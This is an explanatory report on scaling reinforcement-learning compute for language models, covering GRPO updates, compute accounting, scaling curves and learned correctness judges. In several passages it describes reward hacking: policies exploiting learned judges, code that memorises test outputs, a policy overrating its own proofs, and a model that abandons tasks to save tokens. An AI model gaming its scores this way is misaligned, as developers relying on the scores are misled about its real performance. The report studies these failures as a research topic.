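# Scaling reinforcement learning compute and the role of learned judges of correctness and preference

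## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and what the score does

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token of existing text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a person, a fixed program such as a test suite, or another trained model that acts as a judge. Training favors one attempt over another only because of the score, so a fault in the score tends to become a fault in the model.

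### From predicting text to attempting tasks

Pre-training needs no grader, because the text itself contains the answers. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually follows more probable. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on its reasoning model of the same name, describes pre-training on 30 trillion tokens from web pages, code, books, academic papers and news.

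A pre-trained model holds a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has only been pre-trained, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Many web pages read like this. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his presidency and stops. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions.

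One fix is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model trains to reproduce them token by token. This requires people who can write the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that this method also limits a model to the level of its examples. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to tell a better attempt from a worse one.

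### One update, with numbers

The policy is the model being trained. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and its reward is the number it receives as a score. In each training cycle, the policy produces several rollouts for a task, each rollout receives a reward, and an update changes the policy's parameters to make the rollouts with higher rewards more likely.

Many recent models are trained with some version of GRPO, the group-relative update that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and instead compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of several rollouts on the same problem.

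Suppose the policy makes eight rollouts on one maths problem. Two reach the right answer and get a reward of 1; the other six get 0. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each rollout's advantage, the number that steers the update, is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

- for a right rollout, (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ +1.73;
- for a wrong rollout, (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.58.

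The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the two right rollouts and lowers the probability of the tokens in the six wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. Every token in a rollout shares the same advantage, so a pointless detour on the way to a right answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. It takes many rollouts for the useful steps to be reinforced more than the detours.

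A limit called clipping keeps any single update small. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives an example with the usual limit of 20%. If a token had a probability of 0.01, raising it above 0.012 brings the policy no further gain, however good the rollout was.

The same arithmetic gives quite different pushes when the share of right answers changes:

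| Right rollouts out of 8 | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in the group |

The rarer a success is, the more strongly training reinforces it. The absolute size of the reward has no effect. For example, *DAPO* scores right answers 1 and wrong ones −1, but the advantages would be the same with 1 and 0.

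This matters for any score that is less clear-cut than right or wrong. If a judge gives four rollouts 0.50 and the other four 0.51, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the advantages are −1 and +1, so the update is as strong as if half the answers had been right and half wrong. If the 0.01 difference was noise, the policy has trained on noise at full strength. Scoring errors do similar damage. If the scorer in the original example wrongly passes one of the six bad rollouts, that rollout and the two good ones each get an advantage of +1.29, so the update reinforces all three equally.

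In the top and bottom rows of the table, all eight rollouts receive the same reward. None of them differs from the mean, so every advantage is zero, the problem contributes nothing to the update, and the computing time spent on the rollouts is wasted. This is common. In one run that taught a model to use tools in mathematics, *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) discarded 60.7% of all groups because their rollouts were all right or all wrong. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trained a model to assess image quality, counted 3,282 such groups out of 20,832, or 15.75%.

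Developers can keep sampling until every group in the batch contains both right and wrong attempts. When *DAPO* added this step, its score on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single addition. But *MR-IQA-2* needed 1.866 times as many rollouts and about 40% more time per pass through the data, and went back to the plain method for its final version. To limit the waste, Microsoft AI first samples 16 rollouts per problem and runs the full 128 only if between 5% and 80% of the 16 succeed. A second filter then keeps problems with a pass rate between 10% and 80%. As a policy improves, it gets every attempt right on more of its old problems, so a long run needs a steady supply of tasks that the policy solves only some of the time, along with a score that can distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

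### The penalty for moving too far

Nothing described so far limits how much the policy can change as training increases its reward. The traditional way to restrain it is the KL penalty, which is subtracted from the reward. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, normally the policy as it stood at the start. For one rollout, the training program takes the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the policy now gives that text and the probability that the reference model gives it. The divergence is the average of this value over the policy's rollouts, measured in units called nats. A rollout that has become 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start has moved by 2 nats. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the penalty is 0.2, which reduces a reward of 1 to 0.8. A change in behaviour therefore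 improves the policy's overall score only if it adds more reward than penalty.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token because the learned judge that supplied their reward was fallible. A policy trained long enough against such a judge can reach over-optimisation, the stage at which the judge's score still rises while true quality stalls or falls. Their judge had learned mostly from answers by models close to the starting policy, so its scores for very different answers were extrapolations.

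Later recipes weakened or removed the KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. Guo and colleagues used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty never tied the policy to its original state for long. *DAPO* removed the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it began. It scored answers with a fixed rule, which makes drift less worrying. Microsoft AI's stated objective also has no KL term, although some of its rewards come from learned judges.

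### Three sources of a score

The most direct way to score an answer is to have a person rate it. Ouyang and colleagues had roughly 40 contractors, who could rate an answer's overall quality from 1 to 7, and used such ratings to evaluate their models. But human rating is too slow to supply the reward during large-scale training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first of the two models that Guo and colleagues describe, went through 10,400 updates with 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Rating them at one minute each would take one person about 44 years of full-time work, and many were thousands of tokens long.

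A programmatic check is a fixed program that scores a rollout. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, gives the example of a question asking for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The policy writes its final answer in a box, a few lines of code extract it, and the reward is 1 if it equals 77. For programming tasks, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the policy's code on known inputs. Lambert's example asks for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers and tests it on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. Such checks take little compute and are consistent, but they score only what they test. A function that returned 0, 1 and 55 for those three inputs and wrong values for all others would also score 1. Reward hacking means gaining reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure, and it can happen with any source of scores.

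A learned judge is a trained model whose output serves as the reward. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. No single wording is correct, so the score has to reflect clarity, accuracy and completeness. A model that has learned what readers prefer can estimate those qualities. This report calls such a model a preference judge; many papers call it a reward model. A correctness judge, often called a "verifier", decides whether an answer or a step is right. Microsoft AI uses one for some science problems to compare the policy's final answer with a known solution that may be worded differently.

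### From InstructGPT to DeepSeek-R1

The method that made reinforcement learning standard for language models used a learned judge of preference. For InstructGPT, in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by contractors. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a judge with 6 billion parameters learned to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, the team trained the policy with PPO to raise the judge's score. Contractors preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In 2025, Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero on mathematics, code and logic using only programmatic checks, without any demonstrations, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They avoided learned judges for the reasoning tasks because they had observed policies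 hacking them in large training runs. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, did train against preference judges on general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final stage, because more steps risked hacking.

Those 400 steps were important. Over that final stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to everyday requests, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its score on AIME 2024 rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. The stage mixed both kinds of reward, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the judges, but it came mainly on the kind of task that programs can't check. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable reward for a task such as writing is hard to construct, and that scaling up reinforcement learning without one remains an open problem. Training runs have since grown so much that Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, believes reinforcement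 learning on balance uses more computing power than pre-training. Microsoft AI now takes its rewards from executed code, trained preference judges and ordinary language models with grading instructions.

Three claims about learned judges are at stake in this shift.

1. **Larger training runs need learned judges.** The case rests on the tasks that programs cannot score. Writing is the obvious one, but Guo and colleagues also left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because their correctness was hard to determine.
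2. **Judges make the scoring system less likely to fail.** A judge that reads the code could catch the Fibonacci function with three memorised answers. DeepSeek's experience points the other way, since the team avoided judges precisely because policies exploited them.
3. **The data behind judges is far smaller than the data behind pre-training.** R1's helpfulness judge learned from 66,000 comparisons, each a pair of answers with a label for the better one, whereas the model's pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens. The gap looks enormous, but InstructGPT's judge began as a fine-tuned GPT-3, so it had all of GPT-3's pre-training behind it before it learned from a single comparison.

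## What it means to scale reinforcement learning compute

Scaling compute means using more computation in training, by running it for longer, on more chips, or both. The usual measures of size are roughly proportional in pre-training, since doubling the tokens roughly doubles the arithmetic and the time on the same chips. These measures diverge in reinforcement learning, so the same run can look larger or smaller than pre-training depending on which one a developer reports.

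### Four ways to measure a run

The most common measure is the GPU-hour, which is one hour of use of one graphics processor, the type of chip that does most of the computation in training. Anyone who knows the size of the cluster and the length of the run can calculate it. Reflection AI makes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It trained its model Beam with reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026). That is 10,500 × 28 × 24, or about 7.1 million GPU-hours. The figure includes any time the chips spent waiting, and a GB300 can do much more arithmetic in an hour than the older H800 chips that DeepSeek used for R1. The figure also excludes all other machines, such as the CPUs that ran the sandboxes, the isolated computing environments where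 Beam practised tasks. Reflection's fleet peaked at 883,006 virtual CPUs.

A second measure is the number of arithmetic operations. By a standard approximation, generating one token takes about two operations for each parameter in use, and training on that token takes about six. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses 23 billion for any one token, so generating a token takes about 46 billion operations and training on it takes about 138 billion. If a run generates each token once and trains on it once, generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic.

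Generating rollouts usually takes a much larger share of the time than of the arithmetic. In pre-training, the whole passage already exists, so a GPU can process its tokens in parallel. A rollout is generated one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to fetch parameters from memory but does fairly little arithmetic with them. Running many rollouts together lets the GPU use each fetch for all of them, but a few long rollouts tend to continue after the rest have finished, and a rollout that calls a test suite has to wait for the result. GRPO adds to the amount of generation because it uses groups of rollouts, which is why SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described the method in June 2025 as "inference heavy" (inference means running a model to produce text). GPU-hours therefore overstate how much arithmetic reinforcement learning does compared with pre-training.

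A rollout count doesn't depend on how busy the chips were, but rollouts vary greatly in length. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run took 100,000 GPU-hours. It produced 5.3 million rollouts, at a little over one GPU-minute each. Beam's run produced more than 100 million, at roughly four GPU-minutes each. Beam had about 19 times as many rollouts as R1-Zero but used 71 times as many GPU-hours, even though its chips were faster and its model had fewer active parameters. The most likely reason is that Beam's tasks, mostly coding and tool use, take longer to attempt.

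The number of distinct tasks is a separate quantity, because a developer can multiply rollouts by repeating the same problems. Khatri and colleagues did this with a set of about 53,000 maths problems, so "more compute" in their experiments means more passes through that set. With 48 problems per update and 16 rollouts per problem, one pass takes about 1,100 updates. Large commercial runs now use far more tasks. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) mentions hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, and Lambert puts the usual scale at about a million environments, meaning tasks packaged with the software needed to attempt and score them. Each of those environments needs some source of reward, whereas another pass through old problems reuses the existing scorer.

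### From a twentieth of pre-training to a multiple of it

In December 2026 Lambert compared three models by the GPU-hours that went into each stage:

| Model | Pre-training, million GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, million GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 | 0.14 | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 | about 7.1 | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 (estimate) | about 0.44 | about 4 times (estimate) |

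The last row is the least certain. Thinking Machines disclosed that pre-training took under three days but not how many GPUs it used, so Lambert assumed about 1,500. The ratio can also mislead, because Inkling 2 Small has the highest of the three mainly due to its short pre-training. Its reinforcement learning run used only about three times as many GPU-hours as R1's. Beam's used about 50 times as many as R1's, which makes it the better example of growth in absolute terms.

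Lambert adds that reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic is smaller than its share of GPU-hours. The three developers' figures don't show how much smaller. Beam's reinforcement learning did less arithmetic than its pre-training if the chips averaged less than about 59% (1 ÷ 1.7) as much arithmetic per hour during reinforcement learning as during pre-training. For Inkling 2 Small, the threshold is about 25%. Beam could plausibly fall on either side of its threshold because text generation makes poor use of a chip's arithmetic units. It is safe to say that reinforcement learning has overtaken pre-training in GPU-hours, but it may not have done so in arithmetic.

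Estimates for whole companies also show compute shifting from pre-training to post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. In June 2025 SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, still described laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pre-training. Its later estimates, which Lambert reproduces, combine the compute of Anthropic and OpenAI. Pre-training falls from 67% of the total in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training rises from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections, and the shares cover all of a company's work, so they don't give the ratio for any one model. As a partial check, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. That is a somewhat smaller share for research than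 SemiAnalysis's figures imply at either end of the period, and the estimate doesn't separate pre-training from reinforcement learning.

### A curve with a ceiling

More compute is worth buying only if performance keeps rising, and until late 2025 developers had no agreed way of predicting whether it would. Khatri and colleagues, working mostly at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. They set aside 1,000 of their maths problems and, every 100 updates, had the policy attempt each of them 16 times. The pass rate is the share of those attempts that the scorer marks as right. They found that in stable runs it follows an S-shaped curve:

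R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far, in GPU-hours, R(C) is the pass rate at that point and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. Training determines the other three numbers:

- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that midpoint.

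Take an invented recipe that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, B = 2 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours. After 4,000 GPU-hours, C_mid / C is 0.5, its square is 0.25, and 1 / 1.25 is 0.8. The run has made 80% of its possible 40-point gain, so the pass rate is 52%. A second invented recipe has a higher ceiling, 65%, but needs 4,000 GPU-hours to reach its midpoint:

| GPU-hours | Recipe with ceiling 60% | Recipe with ceiling 65% |
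|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.0% | 22.6% |
| 2,000 | 40.0% | 29.0% |
| 4,000 | 52.0% | 42.5% |
| 8,000 | 57.6% | 56.0% |
| 16,000 | 59.4% | 62.4% |
| 32,000 | 59.8% | 64.3% |

A team that compared the two at 8,000 GPU-hours would pick the wrong one for a long run. Khatri and colleagues saw this with real recipes. For example, smaller batches performed better early in training but worse later.

They address this by fitting the curve to the first part of a run and extrapolating. In their largest experiment, they fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, and the prediction closely matched the pass rate at 100,000. The extrapolation also held for a larger model, from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, so a smaller difference between two recipes' ceilings is little evidence that one recipe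 is better.

The largest reported change to the ceiling, from 0.52 to 0.61, came from computing the model's last layer at higher precision in both the program that generates rollouts and the one that updates the policy. Training clusters use separate programs for these tasks, and rounding differences make them compute different probabilities for the same token. Replacing *DAPO*'s clipped update rule with CISPO, which caps the weight of a token that has reached the clipping limit instead of dropping it from the update, also helped. Larger batches raised the ceiling too, as did allowing rollouts of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, although longer rollouts slowed the early stages. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

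Other choices mostly affected speed. When the generating chips kept working during updates, training reached about the same ceiling sooner because less of the cluster sat idle. The horizontal axis is in GPU-hours, so better engineering steepens the curve even if the policy learns nothing more from each rollout. Dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, performed about as well as dividing by the whole batch's or not dividing at all.

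The distinction between ceiling and speed was less clear than the first experiments suggested. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time. Hardly any reversal moved the ceiling, and the differences were mostly in speed. Going back to *DAPO*'s update rule, which had looked like a serious handicap, reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77. In the formula, climbing from 20% to 80% of the total gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute, so the reversal raises that multiple from about 4.0 to 4.8. A change that greatly improves a fragile recipe may do little when the recipe is already sound, and the ceiling depends on the whole recipe, including the model and the problems.

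### What the height of the curve measures

The measured pass rate depends on the scorer. ScaleRL's main experiments use maths problems with checkable answers, so scorer error is a modest concern there, but the formula would fit just as well with a worse scorer. Suppose a scorer accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones. A policy that is right half the time then has a measured pass rate of 55%. If training teaches the policy to produce the kind of wrong answer the scorer accepts, the measured rate can climb towards 100% while the true rate stays at 50% or drops. The fitted ceiling would then be high even though the policy was no more often correct. Khatri and colleagues leave judges that write out their reasoning to future work, so their study doesn't establish that training against a learned judge scales as predictably.

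Even a sound scorer measures performance only on the problems it is given. In the small-batch runs, the pass rate on the held-out problems kept improving after results on outside benchmarks had stalled. In ScaleRL's own large run, however, scores on the AIME 2024 contest rose along with the pass rate.

Microsoft AI's June 2026 report on MAI-Thinking-1 directly plots the policy's scores on outside benchmarks over the course of training. The benchmarks are AIME 2025, a hard subset of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The report describes the gains as log-linear over many thousands of updates, which means that multiplying the amount of training by a given factor adds about the same number of points each time. This is compatible with ScaleRL's curve, whose middle stretch is almost straight when the compute axis is logarithmic.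 In the first invented recipe above, the doublings from 1,000 to 2,000 and from 2,000 to 4,000 GPU-hours each add 12 points. The curves must eventually flatten because scores can't exceed 100%, and the finished model's 97.0% on AIME 2025 leaves at most 3 points to gain.

Microsoft AI trained three specialist models and then merged their abilities into one. The three headline curves come from only two of these, the specialists in science and in coding with tools. The third specialist, for helpfulness and safety, depends much more on judgments of preference.

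### How much each further gain costs

A log-linear climb is a good sign for stability, but each equal gain requires a multiple of the compute used for the one before. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argued in November 2025 that the compute required would soon become prohibitive. Ord compares reinforcement learning with inference, because a reasoning model also improves when it can write more tokens before answering. A 100-fold increase in inference compute typically takes such a model from about 20% to 80% on a benchmark, whereas the same improvement through reinforcement learning takes about a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

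The evidence comes mainly from charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. On o1's launch chart, 100 times more inference raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. A later chart covering o1 and o3 shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training. The increase in reinforcement learning needed to match the 60-point gain from inference can therefore be rounded to 10,000-fold. The first chart's slope gives about 4,300-fold and the second's about 7,400-fold, both far above the 100-fold increase in inference that produced the same gain.

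Ord calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning adds little to total training compute while it is tiny compared with pre-training. If it grows from 1% of pre-training compute to 10%, the total rises by about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that the model had reached equal levels in July 2025. Ord thought 10 or 100 times more training might bring another jump or two in reasoning ability, but expected that further scaling would then require large increases in total compute.

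Ord's boldest estimate, which has less evidence behind it than the others, is that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. He combines the OpenAI slopes with two earlier estimates of how inference trades against training, one of which comes from experiments with board games. An error in either of those earlier estimates changes the result by orders of magnitude.

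The runs of 2026 support this accounting. By Ord's method, a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply Beam's total training compute in GPU-hours by about 6.7, and Inkling 2 Small's by about 8.2. Microsoft AI's curves have the shape Ord describes, in which gains require large increases in compute, but they don't confirm the particular slope.

These results count more strongly against the forecast that scaling was nearly over. Developers increased reinforcement learning compute beyond the amount used for pre-training, and *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (2026), a Korean summary of Reflection's announcement, reports that Beam's performance kept rising as the company added compute. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) likewise attributes the major capability gains of late 2025 to increased reinforcement learning compute.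 These observations show that returns continued, but they don't show the return on each tenfold increase, which is the subject of Ord's argument. Thinking Machines Lab credits Inkling 2 Small's improvement to every stage of training, including more efficient pre-training, so its higher benchmark scores can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either.

ScaleRL also suggests that the 10,000-fold figure depends on the model and the test. With B at about 2, a run needs only four times as much compute to go from 20% to 80% of its possible gain. B would have to be about 0.3 for that to take 10,000 times as much. The comparison is loose, because ScaleRL measures progress towards the ceiling of one small model on one set of problems, while OpenAI's charts measure absolute scores on a hard contest. Once a run like ScaleRL's nears its ceiling, more compute adds almost nothing, which is worse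 than Ord's slope. Further progress then depends on raising the ceiling with a larger model, longer rollouts or a better recipe, and a single slope for compute leaves those changes out.

Beam also shows that extra training compute can reduce the cost of inference as well as raise a score, a benefit that Ord's comparison misses. Ord expected most future gains to come from longer reasoning, which adds a cost every time someone uses the model. Reflection used reinforcement learning partly to make answers shorter, by penalising unnecessary tokens. Ioannis Antonoglou, Reflection's chief technology officer, told Marshall that a model trained naively this way "will just learn to not solve the task", since giving up also saves tokens. Reflection therefore ran a very large amount of reinforcement learning, after which, Antonoglou said, a model learns to solve the task and stay brief. Beam still trails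 the similarly sized DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on seven of nine results in Reflection's own comparison.

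## Judges of correctness

The results in a scaling curve depend on which answers the scorer accepts. A few lines of code can score a sum, but no fixed program can grade a proof written in ordinary prose or a chemistry answer phrased in an unexpected way. For these, developers use a correctness judge, which is normally a language model. It is usually called a "verifier", but the name overstates its reliability because language models make mistakes.

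### Three jobs, shown on one problem

A recipe for 4 people needs 3 cups of flour. How many cups do 6 people need? The answer key says 4.5. Suppose a policy produces three solutions:

- **A:** Six people are 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 times as many. Then 3 × 1.5 makes four and a half cups.
- **B:** 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. Then 3 + 1.5 = 4.5.
- **C:** There are 2 more people, so 3 + 2 = 5.

Solution B adds where it should multiply and reaches the right number by luck. For 8 people, the same method would give 5 cups instead of 6. The table shows how a string-matching program and three kinds of judge would score the solutions, assuming the judges make no mistakes.

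| Scorer | What it reads | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String match | final answer, answer key | wrong | right | wrong |
| Reference-matching judge | question, final answer, answer key | right | right | wrong |
| Reference-free judge | question, whole solution | right | wrong | wrong |
| Step-level judge | question, each step in turn | both steps right | second step wrong | only step wrong |

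The string match rejects the only sound solution, because "four and a half cups" does not match "4.5", and accepts the one that is right by luck. A more careful program could convert fractions and strip units, but policies keep producing new phrasings. A reference-matching judge has the easiest job of the three, because it only has to recognise whether two expressions mean the same thing, but it still passes solution B.

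A reference proof is a guide to what a valid argument looks like. The audit in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) accepts other methods, reordered arguments and valid shortcuts if they establish the result.

A reference-free judge must check the solution without an answer key. Here it could divide 4.5 cups among 6 people, get 0.75 cups each, and check that 3 cups among 4 people gives the same amount. This confirms the number, but the judge must also read the reasoning to reject solution B.

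A step-level judge also locates the error. The developer can then penalise the addition in solution B but not the correct division before it, whereas the basic GRPO update would treat both steps alike. According to *Turing Agent* (2026), a paper on agents for formal verification, step-level checking of proofs also involves tracking local assumptions and distinguishing unresolved steps from steps shown to be wrong.

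### From solutions to a reward

To train a judge, developers first collect solutions, some right and some wrong, usually by having a model attempt each problem several times. They then label each solution. If the problem has a known answer, a program can easily label solutions by checking their final answers, but it would label solution B "right" and so teach the judge to accept reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. Proofs have to be read by experts, and labeling individual steps requires someone to find the first wrong one.

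In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) used labels that were easy to produce and removed the problems on which those labels were unreliable. They discarded proofs, ambiguous questions, multi-part questions and anything whose answer wasn't a single numeric expression. For mathematics, this left 628 questions and 3,634 examples, each consisting of a question and two attempted solutions.

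The next step is to train the judge to predict the labels. In the older method, the model reads a solution and outputs one number, the probability that the solution is correct. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI trained verifiers of this kind on grade-school maths problems and used them to pick the highest-scoring of many sampled solutions. Step-level reward models later scored each step of a solution in the same way.

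Many newer judges are generative, which means they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Developers often train them using reinforcement learning, with the judge as the policy. The judge writes several assessments of the same solution, and the update reinforces those whose verdicts match the label. Garg and colleagues' judge gives each solution a rating v from 0 to 10. The training program converts the rating to a probability that the solution is right, p = 0.1 + 0.08v, and gives the judge a reward of ln p if the solution is right or ln(1 − p) if it is wrong.

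| Rating | p | Reward if the solution is right | Reward if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 7.5 | 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0 | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.11 |

The formula penalizes a confident mistake far more than a cautious one. If a type of solution is right 70% of the time, the judge gets the highest average reward by rating it 7.5, so the formula rewards ratings that accurately reflect uncertainty. Before this training, the model gave high ratings to almost everything.

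The last step turns the verdict into a reward for the policy. The developer can score "right" as 1 and "wrong" as 0, use the judge's probability directly, or average several independent verdicts. If six of eight assessments pass a solution, for example, its reward is 0.75. The policy update then uses this number like any other score.

### A second judge for the first one's criticisms

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a judge that scores proofs without a reference solution, then trained a policy against it. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The judge learned to write an analysis listing any problems and then give a score. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute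 difference between its score and the expert's, so it earned 0.5 if it gave a proof 0.5 and the expert had given it 1.

If a proof deserves a 0, this reward gives the judge full marks for scoring it 0, even when the error the judge describes doesn't exist. To fix this, Shao and colleagues had experts rate the judge's analyses, then trained a second judge on those ratings to check whether each alleged problem is real and whether the problems justify the score. They multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's rating, so a correct score supported by an invented error earned little reward.

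The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the second judge, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The second judge also supplied the training signal, so its ratings are weaker evidence than new ratings by experts would have been.

The policy had to write a proof and then assess it in the same format. Its reward was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its self-score) × (second judge's rating of its self-assessment).

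A perfect proof with a sound self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns up to 0.24 if the policy marks it as worthless and explains why, but nothing if the policy marks it as perfect. Shao and colleagues added this term because the policy tended to declare its proof correct when asked to write and assess it in a single response, even when the separate judge easily found flaws.

As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find, and the judge needed new labels to keep finding them. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by running the first judge many times on each new proof and having the second judge check every reported error. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score passed that check, the proof received that score. If the second judge confirmed none of the reported errors, the proof received a 1. The remaining proofs went to experts or were left out. In the last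 two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

Human experts graded the final results. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. These results also depended on heavy use of the judge after training. For each problem, the system wrote 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. DeepSeek's own judge graded a separate comparison, in which the model outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems. This comparison is weaker evidence because the policy had trained to satisfy earlier versions of that judge.

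### Spending more computation on each verdict

Letting the judge calculate can also improve its verdicts. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter judge that breaks a solution into steps and can run Python code to check them. It examines each solution twice. The forward pass follows the argument from the premises and would stop at the addition in solution B. The backward pass starts from the final answer and checks whether it meets the conditions of the problem. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the judge on 15,000 worked examples of checking, then used reinforcement learning on 50,000 more, with a reward of 1 for a verdict that matched the label and −1 for one that didn't.

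The judge chose the best of 128 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and was right 79.0% of the time. The main comparison is with Skywork-V2, a judge that outputs a single number, which was right 53.8% of the time. But the untrained base model reached 72.4% when asked to judge the same solutions, so the new method added only 6.6 points of the 25.2-point lead over Skywork-V2. It also used more than three times as many tokens per verdict as the base model. On the easier GSM8K problems, an existing step-level judge scored 95.4%, compared with 93.3% for the new judge.

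*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved verdicts without any training. A language model asked for a score from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each score, and the usual practice is to keep only the most likely one. The paper instead averages the scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one solution gets a 5 with 90% probability and a 4 with 10%, while another gets a 5 with 60% and a 4 with 40%. The usual practice gives both a 5, but the averages are 4.9 and 4.6. The paper also used a 20-point scale, repeated the evaluation and scored three criteria separately.

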